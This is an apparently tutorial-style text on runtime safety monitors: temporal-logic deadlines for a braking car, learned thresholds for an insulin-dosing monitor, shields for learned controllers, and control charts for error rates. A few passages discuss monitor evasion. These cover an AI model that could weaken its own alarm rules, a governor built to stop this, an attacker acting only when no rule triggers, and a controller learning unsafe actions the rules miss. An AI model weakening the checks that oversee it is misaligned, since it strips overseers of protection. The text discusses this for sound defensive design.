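For the braking car, the hazard is the state in which it can no longer stop, which it reaches well before the collision. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/2a metres to stop. At constant speed it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds. If the rule triggers at a time to collision of c₀, the time available for reacting to a stationary pedestrian is

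r = c₀ − v/2a

At 70 km/h (19.4 metres per second) and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, this gives 1.5 − 1.62, or about −0.12 seconds. The illustrative rule is therefore unsafe at that speed, because the car needs 31.5 metres to stop and has only 29.2 when the rule first applies. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the rule is adequate only up to about 52 km/h. Raising the trigger from 1.5 to 2 seconds leaves 0.38 seconds at 70 km/h.

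Suppose the stages of the response take at most these times:

| Stage | Time (s) | Distance at 70 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: waiting for the next camera image | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| Detection: running the network | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Decision: checking the result and sending the command | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Actuation: building up brake pressure | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| Total | 0.33 | 6.4 |

The response fits within the time budget, with 0.05 seconds to spare. Waiting for a second image to confirm the pedestrian, in order to reduce ghost braking, would add 0.1 seconds and exceed the budget. The designers would then have to trigger the rule earlier, which may cause more needless braking.

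The limit in the formula has to be shorter than 0.38 seconds because its clock starts only when a measurement enters the trace. Subtracting 0.10 seconds for sensing leaves 0.28 seconds. That is still too long if the monitor has to apply a backup brake when the main system fails, because it would detect the failure at the last moment when full braking could still help, and the backup brake needs another 0.15 seconds to take hold. The time allowed then has to cover sensing (0.10), the main system's remaining stages (0.23) and the backup brake (0.15), for a total of 0.48 seconds, which requires a trigger of about 2.1 seconds.

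A rule needs a margin to allow for reaction time, measured in the same unit as the rule's limit. For the car, the margin is a distance of almost 2 metres for every tenth of a second of reaction time. For a robot with speed limit vmax, the margin below vmax must be at least the robot's acceleration multiplied by its response time.

A limit on one variable can be a poor substitute for this calculation. Pilots learn to abort a take-off only below a decision speed called V1. Favarò (2016), in *Safety Supervisory Control, Model-Based Hazard Monitoring, and Temporal Logic*, notes that some take-offs aborted below V1 still end in accidents and some aborted above it do not. Favarò instead calculates a hazard level from a model of the aircraft and the conditions when the pilot aborts, which accounts for both cases.

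### Waiting for the verdict

When c drops below 1.5 seconds, a monitor can't report late braking until 0.3 seconds have passed, because the car may still brake in time. It can report success as soon as the car brakes hard. If a rule requires a condition to hold throughout an interval, the monitor can report a violation immediately but has to wait until the interval ends to report success. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) treats an obligation with a deadline as "inconclusive" until the response arrives or the deadline passes.

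When one time interval is nested inside another, their upper limits add up. The rule that a signal must settle within 600 time units and then stay calm for 300 can take up to 900 units to decide. This maximum is called the rule's horizon.

In one of the two runs from the worked example, the car braked too late. The time to collision dropped below 1.5 at 0.2 seconds, and the decelerations at 0.1-second intervals from then on were 0, 1, 3 and 5. An ordinary monitor reports the violation at 0.5 seconds. Only one of the four remedies for such delays would make this report earlier.

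**Past-time formulas.** Ulus (2019), in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks*, argues that monitors should use only formulas about the past, because a delayed verdict "may be too late" for a controller to use. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) also uses only past-time formulas, because they require a limited history and no prediction. Chalupa and colleagues convert rules with a finite horizon to past-time formulas by moving the reference time back by the length of the horizon, as in the last row of the table of forms.

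The converted rule always gives an immediate result, but that result applies to the moment 0.3 seconds earlier. It detects the late braking at 0.5 seconds, the same time as the original. It can be slower to report success, because it does so only at the horizon. To detect failures sooner, the engineer has to change the requirement, for example by adding a rule that the brake command must come within 0.05 seconds. That rule would reveal a missing command long before the car fails to slow down.

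**Unknown verdicts.** Kenwright and colleagues' monitors return true, false or unknown, and the verdict stays unknown until no possible continuation could change the result. In the car-following simulation, one rule required the gap to return to at least 6 metres within four steps, from every start in a given window. The horizon was ten half-second steps, and the monitor returned true at step 7, 1.5 seconds before the horizon ended. Another rule required a gap of 10 metres and allowed the car a few steps to recover it. The gap became too small at step 11, and the monitor reported the violation at step 14, when the time for recovery had run out.

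These monitors are fast; the slowest of the eight that Kenwright and colleagues tested took about 0.2 microseconds per step on a laptop. Deciding what to do while the verdict is unknown is harder. If the switch passes the model's output on, the monitor may be too late to stop a dangerous command, but if the switch blocks the output, the system may hardly ever act. A rule that begins with an unlimited G can never get a true verdict during operation, so blocking output whenever the verdict is unknown would stop the system permanently.

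**Robustness intervals.** Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, calculate the lowest and highest robustness the finished trace could have, using the smallest and largest possible values for data that have not arrived yet. If the whole interval is below zero, the trace has violated the rule, and if it is above zero, the trace has satisfied it.

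In the late run, the deceleration at 0.4 seconds is 3. The rule's condition is true by a margin of 0.1, so the result for the obligation that began at 0.2 seconds can't be lower than −0.1. The next deceleration could be as high as 8, so the result could still reach 8 − 6 = 2. The interval of possible results is therefore −0.1 to 2, and the outcome is undecided. At 0.5 seconds the deceleration is only 5, and the interval shrinks to the single value −0.1.

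Deshmukh and colleagues used intervals to abort simulations once the verdict was certain, which saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments. But intervals can be slow to calculate. In *mstlo*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested a rule with nested windows of 1,000 and 100 seconds, sampled once a second. Ordinary delayed robustness took 0.29 microseconds per sample and early true-or-false verdicts took 0.27, while intervals took 469. For an "until" rule with a 1,000-second window, intervals took 2,730 microseconds per sample. The calculation time grows with the number of samples in the window, so intervals should be fast enough for the braking rule, which covers four samples.

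**Prediction.** The interval was wide at 0.4 seconds because the calculation allowed the deceleration to jump from 3 to 8 in a tenth of a second. Suppose tests show that the brakes can increase the deceleration by at most 2 metres per second squared per step. At 0.3 seconds the deceleration is 1 and two steps remain, so it can reach at most 5 by the deadline. The monitor can therefore report the violation at 0.3 seconds, 0.2 seconds earlier than any of the other methods.

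| Remedy | Reports the late braking at | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Past-time formula | 0.5 s | Stored history; success also comes only at the horizon |
| "Not yet known" verdict | 0.5 s | Someone must decide what the system does in the meantime |
| Robustness interval | 0.5 s | Much more computation for long windows |
| Prediction with a limit on the brakes | 0.3 s | An accurate model |

An early warning based on a model can be wrong if the model is wrong. Deshmukh and colleagues caution against formally trusting a predicted robustness value while data are missing. A proven limit on what the brakes can do is safer than a best guess, but if a mechanic fits stronger brakes, the monitor will raise false alarms. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) addresses this by using one model for two checks. The monitor first compares the observed events with the model, then considers only the futures the model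 allows. It reports a mismatch with the model separately from a broken rule, so an engineer can tell whether the prediction still has a sound basis.

A monitor can also use a model to calculate when it doesn't need sensor readings. *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a factory robot that has to reach a charging station within 10 minutes without hitting a conveyor. When the robot is too far from any conveyor to reach one within 2 minutes, the monitor can switch off its sensors for that time to save energy. Wang and colleagues prove that their monitor misses no violation if the model is correct. But if someone parks a trolley in the robot's path while the sensors are off, the monitor won't detect it.

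### What happens between samples

A monitor misses whatever happens between samples, so Roop and colleagues define Synchronous STL, in which time advances in equal steps called ticks. They prove that a sampled trace and the continuous signal get the same verdict if the signal doesn't change within a tick, a condition they call the Signal Invariance Hypothesis.

The condition holds exactly for a digital output that changes only at ticks, such as a brake command. In Roop and colleagues' heart model, a program produces the signal values every millisecond, so the signals meet the condition by design. For one activation of the upper chambers at tick 625, the monitor checks ticks 805 to 865 and finds the response at about tick 835.

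The distance to a pedestrian changes continuously, so it does not meet the condition. For such signals, Roop and colleagues suggest sampling at no less than twice the signal's highest frequency, a limit known as the Nyquist rate. They say that no relevant change would then escape the monitor, but a signal can still cross a rule's threshold between samples. For example, a wave that swings between −1 and 1 once a second has a Nyquist rate of two samples a second. Even at four samples a second, if the samples fall midway between the peaks and the zero crossings, each one is about 0.71 or −0.71. The rule "x is always below 0.9" then holds at every sample, although the wave breaks it once a second. Reconstructing the wave from the samples would reveal the peak, but only comparing each sample with the threshold would not.

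For physical signals, Fainekos and Pappas give a more useful check, which limits how far a signal may move between samples compared with the robustness. If the distance can shrink by at most 2 metres between samples and the rule requires 6 metres, the monitor should check for at least 8 metres at each sample. Kenwright and colleagues leave the relation between the continuous and the sampled signal outside their scope. Their ticks last half a second, so a car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres between checks. This is adequate for testing the logic in simulation, but a real car would need much shorter ticks.

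Converting seconds to ticks can also change a rule. Synchronous STL rounds both ends of an interval down. With ticks of 50 milliseconds, the heart rule's 180 to 240 milliseconds become 3 to 4 ticks, or 150 to 200 milliseconds. The monitor would accept a response that comes 30 milliseconds too early and reject one at 230 milliseconds, which is on time. Choosing a tick that divides both limits evenly avoids this. Many programming languages also calculate 0.3 / 0.1 as slightly less than 3, which rounds down to 2, so it is safer to store the limit as a whole number of ticks.

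### Late messages and clocks that disagree

The calculations so far assume that every measurement arrives on time and in order. In a car, the radar, camera and brakes may send messages over a shared network. At 70 km/h, a distance reading that is 0.2 seconds old is wrong by almost 4 metres.

If senders number their messages, a monitor that receives message 8 without message 7 can detect the gap but can't determine whether message 7 is lost or late. Numbering doesn't help when a sensor stops sending, because no later message reveals the gap. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) therefore combines numbering with regular heartbeat messages and a timeout. The monitor abstains when a missing message could change the verdict. Checking that the sender is still running isn't enough, since the network can drop messages from a working sensor.

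Thomsen and colleagues' monitor accepts samples at irregular times, but it gives a verdict for a moment only after every relevant signal has an update, so one sensor that stops sending data can delay the verdict indefinitely. A separate rule on a clock variable, such as "the last radar message is less than 0.2 seconds old", solves this. When that rule is violated, the system should respond as it would to a broken sensor, for example by slowing down.

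When messages arrive out of order, the monitor has to buffer them and wait for late ones. In *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024), the monitor computes the latest time up to which it has every event and evaluates the rule only up to that time. A longer wait makes it less likely that the monitor will miss an event, but leaves less time for braking.

Time stamps may be wrong, because every computer's clock drifts a little. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) points out that someone has to decide which clock to use for a rule such as "within 5 seconds". *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) assumes a known limit ε on the difference between any two clocks and adds "unknown" as a third verdict.

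Suppose the radar's and the brakes' clocks differ by less than 0.05 seconds, and the time stamps show that the car braked 0.27 seconds after the danger began. The true delay was then between 0.22 and 0.32 seconds, so the monitor can't determine whether the car met a limit of 0.3 seconds. It can confirm that the car met the limit only if the recorded delay is at most 0.25 seconds, and that the car missed it only if the recorded delay is at least 0.35. An engineer who can't accept unknown verdicts can set the limit in the rule to 0.25 seconds and tolerate some false alarms.

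### Separate monitors for past, present and future

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes running three monitors side by side. The first checks the current value against fixed limits, so it can't detect that an output has been swinging back and forth for two seconds. The second looks for patterns such as oscillation in a recent time window, but it reacts slowly to a sudden jump. The third extends the current trend to predict whether the output is about to cross a limit. A separate controller combines the monitors' results with the model's output.

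They justify the second monitor by arguing that a single wrong output rarely causes an accident in well-designed industrial systems, because other parts compensate. An error that persists is more dangerous because another part may fail while it lasts.

Kaakai and Raffi report results only for the present-time monitor. They tested it with a model that inspects photographs of welds at a Renault plant. The monitor raises an alarm when an image is too dark, too bright or too blurred for the model to work well. LNE, an independent French testing laboratory, evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor detected between 90% and 100% of the seriously degraded images, depending on the defect, but between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false. The test did not measure whether the monitor catches wrongly classified welds.

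In the braking car, the present-time monitor could check that the controller sends a brake command when the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The near-past monitor could check that the car has slowed down as required, and the near-future monitor could estimate whether the gap will be too small a second from now. The forecast is the least certain of the three checks, because the car ahead may speed up again. If only the forecast shows a problem, a sensible controller would give a warning or brake lightly. It would brake fully if the command is missing or the car isn't slowing down.

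## Setting thresholds from data: an insulin-dosing monitor

The braking car's deadline can be calculated from its speed and its brakes, but an insulin dose has no equally simple limit, because patients differ in how strongly and how quickly they respond. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) therefore took the form of their rules from a hazard analysis and learned the thresholds from simulated patients.

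An artificial pancreas treats type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor measures glucose, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The monitor sits between the controller and the pump. It reads the sensor data and the controller's dose command, and can replace the command before the pump carries it out.

### From two accidents to twelve rules

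The analysis uses the accident model behind STPA and begins with two accidents, or losses. Low blood glucose can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. High blood glucose damages tissue such as the retina and, in extreme cases, causes death. The corresponding hazards are too much insulin and too little insulin, respectively.

Whether a dose is too large depends on the context. Zhou and colleagues describe this context with four variables: blood glucose (BG), insulin on board (IOB), and their rates of change (BG′ and IOB′). Insulin on board is insulin that the pump has delivered but the body has not yet used. The controller has four commands: decrease the insulin rate, increase it, stop delivery, or keep the rate unchanged.

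If each quantity is either high or low and each rate is rising, level or falling, there are 36 contexts, or 144 combinations with the four commands. Software can list the combinations, but engineers and clinicians, or a simulation, must judge which ones lead to a hazard. The result was twelve rules:

| Command | Unsafe when | Hazard | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | Glucose is above target and insulin on board is low, with various trends | Too little insulin | 5 |
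| Increase | Glucose is below target and falling, and insulin on board is high | Too much insulin | 3 |
| Stop | Glucose is above target and insulin on board is low | Too little insulin | 1 |
| Anything except stop | Glucose is below a danger threshold | Too much insulin | 1 |
| Keep | Glucose is above target and rising, and insulin on board is low and not rising | Too little insulin | 1 |
| Keep | Glucose is below target and falling, and insulin on board is high and not falling | Too much insulin | 1 |

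The first rule against decreasing insulin is

G[t₀,tₑ]((BG > BGT ∧ BG′ > 0) ∧ (IOB′ < 0 ∧ IOB < β₁) → ¬decrease)

BGT is the target glucose value, and t₀ and tₑ are the start and end of the run. In plain English, the rule is: "At all times, if glucose is above target and rising, and insulin on board is falling and already below β₁, do not decrease insulin." In this situation the patient needs more insulin, and the little that remains active is running out. A doctor can check this reasoning without knowing formal logic. The analysts don't need to know β₁ at this stage. Each of the twelve rules has one such threshold to learn.

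The table also makes gaps easier to find. All five rules against decreasing insulin require glucose to be rising or falling, so none applies when glucose is high and exactly level.

A companion formula sets a deadline for correcting an unsafe command:

G[t₀,tₑ]((F[0,tₛ] u_c) S context)

Here u_c is a command that is safe in the context, and S means "since". The formula is meant to require a safe command within tₛ of the system entering the dangerous context. Read strictly, it fails on any trace that does not begin in that context, because "since" requires the context to have occurred already. FAME's timely-response template, G(context → F[0,tₛ] u_c), avoids this problem.

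Zhou and colleagues do not derive tₛ, but they suggest an upper limit for it: the time between a fault and the resulting hazard, which averaged about three hours in their OpenAPS simulations. The real deadline must be much earlier, since insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect.

### Learning thresholds from injected faults

To learn the thresholds, Zhou and colleagues needed examples of the controller causing harm. They produced these by fault injection, in which a program corrupts the controller's variables while the controller runs. The program set values to zero, froze them, forced them to their maximum or minimum, or added an error. Each simulation contained one temporary fault, which could represent a software error or an attack.

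They then labelled the dangerous periods with an established risk score for glucose readings in milligrams per decilitre:

risk(BG) = 10 × (1.509 × [(ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381])²

The score is zero at about 112.5 and rises in both directions, which puts low and high readings on a common scale. A reading of 70 scores 7.8, a reading of 180 scores 7.7, and a reading of 50 scores 22.5. Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores for low and high readings separately over a window such as an hour. They marked the window hazardous if the average for low readings exceeded 5 or the average for high readings exceeded 9, and that average was still increasing. The monitor can't use these labels because it has to raise the alarm before the readings become this bad.

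Each threshold has to cover the hazardous traces but lie close to them. For the rule above, the robustness of the predicate IOB < β₁ is r = β₁ − IOB. Suppose three traces ended in a hazard after the controller decreased insulin in this context, with insulin on board at 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 units. A threshold of 10 would cover all three, but the rule would also forbid many harmless reductions.

Minimising squared error, the usual measure of fit, sets the threshold at the average of the three values, 1.4. The trace at 1.8 then has a robustness of −0.4, so the rule does not apply to it, and the monitor would let through a command that led to a hazard. This happens because squared error penalises a threshold equally for being 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low, although for safety a threshold slightly too low is much worse here than one slightly too high.

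Zhou and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss function:

loss(r) = E[e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))]

E means the average over the traces. The first term grows rapidly as r falls below zero, and the second grows steadily as r rises above zero. For a single trace, the loss is 0.88 at r = −0.5 and 0.38 at r = 0.5. In the example, the loss is lowest at a threshold of about 1.92, just above all three traces.

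The loss function does not guarantee this by itself. If four traces lie at 0 and one lies at 3, the loss is lowest at a threshold of about 1.65, which leaves the trace at 3 uncovered. The optimization problem therefore also requires r ≥ 0 for every hazardous trace. The units matter too, as they do for robustness in general. For a single trace, the loss is lowest when the threshold is about 0.5 beyond it, a margin that is noticeable in units of insulin but negligible in milligrams of glucose per decilitre.

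### Scoring an early warning

Ordinary scoring compares the monitor's output with the true state at each moment. An alarm an hour before a hazard would count as false because the patient is still safe at that point. Zhou and colleagues instead scored the monitor with a tolerance window of length δ:

- An alarm is correct if a hazard occurs within δ after it, and false otherwise.
- A hazard counts as missed if no alarm occurs within δ before it.
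- Silence is correct if no hazard occurs within δ.

Suppose δ is two hours and a hazard occurs at 3:00. An alarm at 1:30 counts as correct, but one at 0:30 counts as false, even though the same problem might already have started. A longer window makes more alarms count as correct, so scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same window.

The results below use the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards the monitor detects. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and low if either share is low.

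Zhou and colleagues tested two combinations of controller and simulator. OpenAPS, an open-source controller, ran with Glucosym, whose ten patient models come from data on real adults. The Basal-Bolus controller ran with ten patients from the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for pre-clinical testing. They simulated 882 faults per patient, for a total of 8,820 simulations on each simulator. Each simulation covered about twelve hours without meals or exercise, roughly from after dinner until the next morning. They repeatedly learned from three quarters of the data and tested on the rest.

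| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
| General medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Prediction with a model of the patient | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Neural network reading the last 30 minutes | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| The twelve rules without learned thresholds | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The twelve rules with learned thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Learning the thresholds clearly helped on both simulators. The learned monitor's lead over the other monitors was less consistent, since prediction with a patient model came within 0.02 of it on UVA-Padova. The guidelines' poor result there is also weak evidence, because a similar guideline monitor scored 0.75 when Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment for a later paper.

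The twelve rules had a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per sample, but the monitor raised at least one false alarm in 12% of the hazard-free simulations on Glucosym and 10% on UVA-Padova. The per-simulation rate is closer to the share of nights on which a patient would get a needless alarm. It probably overstates the problem in normal use, because every one of these simulations contained a fault, and some alarms may have been reactions to wrong commands that did no harm.

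### Two hours' warning, and what it prevented

The monitor raised the alarm about two hours before the hazard on average, at least 1.6 hours earlier than the guidelines or the patient model. To find out whether this was early enough, Zhou and colleagues reran the simulations and let four monitors correct the commands. All four stopped the pump if they predicted too much insulin and gave a fixed maximum dose if they predicted too little.

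| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve rules with learned thresholds | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Simple neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Prediction with a model of the patient | 4.3% | 123 |

The decision tree gave the longest advance warning, but it prevented fewer hazards than the rules and caused far more. The difference came from its false alarms, because when it wrongly predicted too little insulin, a patient who was doing well received the maximum dose. A low false-alarm rate is therefore even more important than early warning for a monitor that intervenes automatically.

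The rules still failed to prevent 46% of the hazards. One reason is that once there is too much insulin in the body, the monitor can stop the pump but can't remove the excess. Another is that the monitor uses a fixed response. Zhou and colleagues' framework allows a different correction for each context, but they chose a fixed response so that they could compare monitors that don't all identify the context.

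Choosing better corrections seems to prevent considerably more hazards. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) chose the correction by combining safety rules with a learned prediction of the patient's future glucose. They report that this prevented 92.8% of hazards in simulation without causing new ones, compared with 50.9% for rules alone and 52.7% for a purely data-driven method.

### Whose thresholds?

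The same fault affects patients very differently. On Glucosym, the share of faults that led to a hazard ranged from 6.7% for one patient to 92.4% for another. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared thresholds learned from each patient's own data with thresholds learned from a group of other patients. The table shows the share of hazards the monitor missed for three patients.

| Patient | Own thresholds | Population thresholds |
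|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| H | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| J | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The personal thresholds detected more hazards with almost the same false-alarm rate. Three simulated patients are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, but the shared thresholds missed more than a fifth of the hazards for all three, which is a strong argument against using one set for everyone.

Personal thresholds are difficult to get for a real patient because nobody can inject faults into the patient's pump and wait for a hazard. Thresholds learned only from fault-free simulations failed to produce an alarm in 9% of simulations, and in the repeated experiment they missed 27% of hazards. Engineers therefore need a simulator that matches the patient, and any error in it carries over to the thresholds. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the patient's profile and several days of data from a simulation or the patient's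 own device.

The experiments have other limits. The controller and the monitor share one glucose sensor, and Zhou and colleagues assume that its readings are correct or that another mechanism protects the readings. The simulations also left out snacks and exercise, either of which can change glucose quickly.

### Six rules for driving, and records from real patients

The later paper, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, applies the method to OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that people use in real cars. The hazards are following the car ahead too closely and stopping with no car ahead. The context consists of the headway time (the distance to the car ahead divided by the current speed), the speed relative to that car, and the rate at which the relative speed is changing. One of the six rules is

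G((HWT < β ∧ RS > 0 ∧ RS′ > 0 ∧ ¬decelerate) → F[0,T] H)

HWT is the headway time, RS is the relative speed, and H is the hazard of following too closely. The formula predicts that the hazard will occur within time T if the headway is short and the car is closing in faster and faster without slowing down. Although the insulin rule was a prohibition, the monitor uses this formula the same way and raises an alarm when the left side is true.

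In 4,800 simulations with injected faults, the rules scored an F1 of 0.97, slightly below a neural network's 0.99. Without learned thresholds, the rules scored only 0.66, largely because 29% of the samples that should not have triggered an alarm did. Hazards occurred an average of 6.4 seconds after faults, compared with about three hours for insulin, and the alarms came roughly 2 to 3 seconds before the hazard. The same procedure produced usable rules for two systems in which hazards develop at very different speeds, though Zhou and colleagues had to adapt the number of commands the monitor considers at once.

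They also trained a neural network to estimate the time between an alarm and the hazard. Its average error was 0.12 seconds for driving and 45 minutes for insulin. The insulin alarms in this experiment came about 100 minutes before the hazard, so an estimate that is off by 45 minutes on average is a poor basis for a deadline. The estimates were more useful as a filter, since discarding alarms with implausibly long estimates removed about 60% of the false alarms on OpenPilot and Glucosym.

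The strongest evidence from outside a simulator comes from the records of a six-month clinical trial with 168 patients. Zhou and colleagues learned thresholds from 80% of each patient's data and tested them on the rest. The monitor predicted 99.5% of the serious episodes of high or low glucose, though its F1 score of 0.86 was clearly lower than in the simulations. Zhou and colleagues used far more than several days of data per patient. The monitor only read recorded data, so the test can't show whether its alarms would have prevented any episodes.

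### Would the rules work with a learned controller?

The controllers in the insulin experiments are conventional programs, so the results are not direct evidence about AI. There is still good reason to expect the method to carry over, because an unsafe increase in insulin is just as dangerous when a neural network commands it, and the monitor needs only glucose data and commands. It computes insulin on board from past doses.

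Researchers already use monitors of this form as shields, which block or replace the unsafe actions of a learned controller. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) derives its shields from a mathematical model of the system. The resulting monitor takes only the current state and the proposed action and returns whether the action is allowed.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a rule-based shield for learned insulin controllers, which uses glucose, its trend and insulin on board. If glucose falls below 70, the shield gives every action except a rescue meal (for example, 15 grams) a score of minus infinity, which blocks all insulin and makes the controller choose the meal. The rule resembles Zhou and colleagues' requirement to stop insulin below a danger threshold, but its threshold comes from clinical guidelines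 and is the same for everyone. The meal also lets the shield raise glucose, which Zhou and colleagues' monitor could not do.

The thresholds may not carry over to a learned controller as easily as the form of the rules. Zhou and colleagues fitted them to the mistakes of particular controllers with particular faults, and a learned controller may make different mistakes. They also simulated an attacker who knows all the driving rules and interferes only when none of their conditions hold. The attacker caused no hazards with the learned headway thresholds of 2 to 3 seconds, but some attacks succeeded without an alarm when the thresholds were below 1 second. A controller trained with rewards while a monitor blocks some of its actions could likewise learn unsafe actions that the rules miss, without anyone intending it.

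One response is to let the shield adjust its margin during operation. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, did this for a learned controller of a simulated F-16 engine. Their STL rule requires the airspeed to stay within a band during the last seconds of each manoeuvre, and the shield uses conformal prediction to account for errors in its forecasts. They tested it with an inaccurate aerodynamic model, noisy measurements and sudden changes of target speed. They report that the shield kept the controller within the rule with little loss of performance and was more robust than a shield with fixed rules. This is a single simulated case study, but it addresses the mismatch between model and reality that could also make the insulin thresholds unreliable.

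Written treatment plans can also supply thresholds. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) turns the plans hospitals already use into STL rules for a robot's monitor. After a patient takes a medicine at time t, the expected effect must appear between t + Δ₁ and t + Δ₂, and the prescribed response times set both limits. Setting these limits requires no fault injection, but they are tailored to the patient only as much as the plan is.

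### Changing a rule after deployment

A patient's response to insulin changes over the years, so even well-fitted thresholds go out of date. An AI model could propose new thresholds from recent data, but if it is free to rewrite the rules, it can get rid of every alarm by weakening them.

*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) has an AI model propose revisions and a conventional program, called the governor, decide whether to approve them. The rules have the form "after A, B must follow within a to b time units, with probability at least λ". In the paper's main example, A is an alarm for falling blood oxygen and B is a documented intervention by staff.

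The designer protects part of the trigger and part of the response from revision. The protected part of the trigger could be, for example, the alarms that a clinical protocol classes as critical. The full trigger is "protected part or adaptable part", so no revision can exclude a critical alarm. The full response is "protected part and adaptable part", so no revision can drop the intervention. The designer also fixes the permitted values of a, b and λ. Lanotte proves that these protections survive any sequence of permitted revisions.

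Another theorem covers obligations still open when the rule changes. Suppose an alarm occurs when staff have 8 time units to respond, and the limit drops to 3 before they respond. If they respond 6 units after the alarm, they have met their obligation, because the rule in force when an obligation began continues to apply to it. Without this principle, the same events could count as a success or a failure depending on when a revision took effect.

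Protecting the wording still leaves a gap, because a revised rule can mention the critical alarms and yet fail on all of them. Let w be the share of critical alarms. The overall success rate is

p = w × p_critical + (1 − w) × p_other

If 1% of alarms are critical and staff miss all of these but answer the rest in time, p is 99%. A governor that requires 90% overall would approve the revision. Lanotte calls this a masked core failure. The remedy is to require enough successes among the critical alarms as well as overall.

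The governor tests a proposed rule only on cases that arise after the AI model has proposed it, so the model can't choose a rule to fit the test data. After q cases with an observed success rate p̂, it calculates a cautious lower estimate:

L = p̂ − √(ln(1/δ_q) / 2q), with δ_q = 6δ/(π²q²)

Here δ is the permitted probability of error for that test. Because δ_q shrinks as cases accumulate, the governor can check the result after every case without the total probability of error exceeding δ. It activates the revision once L reaches the required rate both overall and for critical alarms. Lanotte proves that the governor can enforce a chosen limit on the probability of ever approving a revision that fell short in its test, however bad the proposals are.

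In a simulation with 30,000 alarms, an AI model proposed extending the response-time limit from 3 to 8 units. Staff met the new limit for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the critical ones. A governor that checked only the overall rate approved the change after 3,321 alarms, while one that also checked the rate for critical alarms never did. The AI model ranked proposals by their predicted overall success and had no data on the critical alarms, so its proposal was not an attempt to deceive. The simulation's probabilities are invented, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often it would happen in a hospital.

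The extra check is slow when critical cases are rare. With a required success rate of 90% and an error probability of 0.0125, the governor needs 928 critical alarms in a row without a failure. If 1% of alarms are critical, that takes about 92,800 alarms, or about five years on a ward with 50 a day. Statistical tests with stronger assumptions need fewer cases, but the assumptions may be wrong. Until the check is complete, the old rule stays in force, even if it no longer suits the patients.

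Lanotte also states that approval applies only to the cases in the test. If conditions change the next day, the success rate may fall. The test measures whether staff meet the new limit, not whether the limit is safe. If critical patients come to harm after 5 time units without help, a limit of 8 is dangerous even when staff meet it every time. The designer has to derive a deadline from the hazard and use it to exclude unsafe limits from the permitted range beforehand.

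## Control charts for rules about error rates

Many safety rules for AI systems, like the miss-rate rule for the braking car, have to limit how often something goes wrong. A hospital that uses a model to clear normal chest X-rays knows that the model, like radiologists, will sometimes miss a finding. The hospital may accept a certain rate of misses but not twice that rate. Nobody can tell from one X-ray report whether the rate has doubled, because a miss looks the same at either rate.

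Error rates change after deployment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* cites research on 32 datasets from four industries, in which 91% of the models got worse over time.

Statistical process control (SPC) comes from factories, which had the same problem with defective parts. Walter Shewhart pioneered it in the 1920s (Burger, 2025, *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*). Its main tool is the control chart, which updates a statistic with each new observation and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit.

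### From a hazard to a chart limit

Bloomfield and Rushby describe risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. If the severity is fixed, engineers can limit the risk only by limiting how often the system fails. For the X-ray model, the derivation could go as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The hazard is that a patient with a serious finding goes home with a report that says "normal".
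2. The model clears 100,000 X-rays a year, and one missed finding in 100 leads to serious harm. The stakeholders accept at most 20 such cases a year, which allows 2,000 missed findings, or 2% of cleared X-rays.
3. Tests before deployment put the actual rate at 1%. The chart therefore has to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.
4. The staff can investigate about one false alarm a year, so the chart should run for 100,000 X-rays on average before it raises one.

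The last number is an average run length, the mean number of observations before the chart alarms. Engineers want it to be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. Lowering the limit shortens it in both cases, so they have to decide how many false alarms to accept for earlier detection.

### Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts

**A Shewhart chart** compares each batch of outputs with a fixed limit. If p₀ is the normal failure rate and n is the batch size, the usual upper limit is

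p₀ + 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

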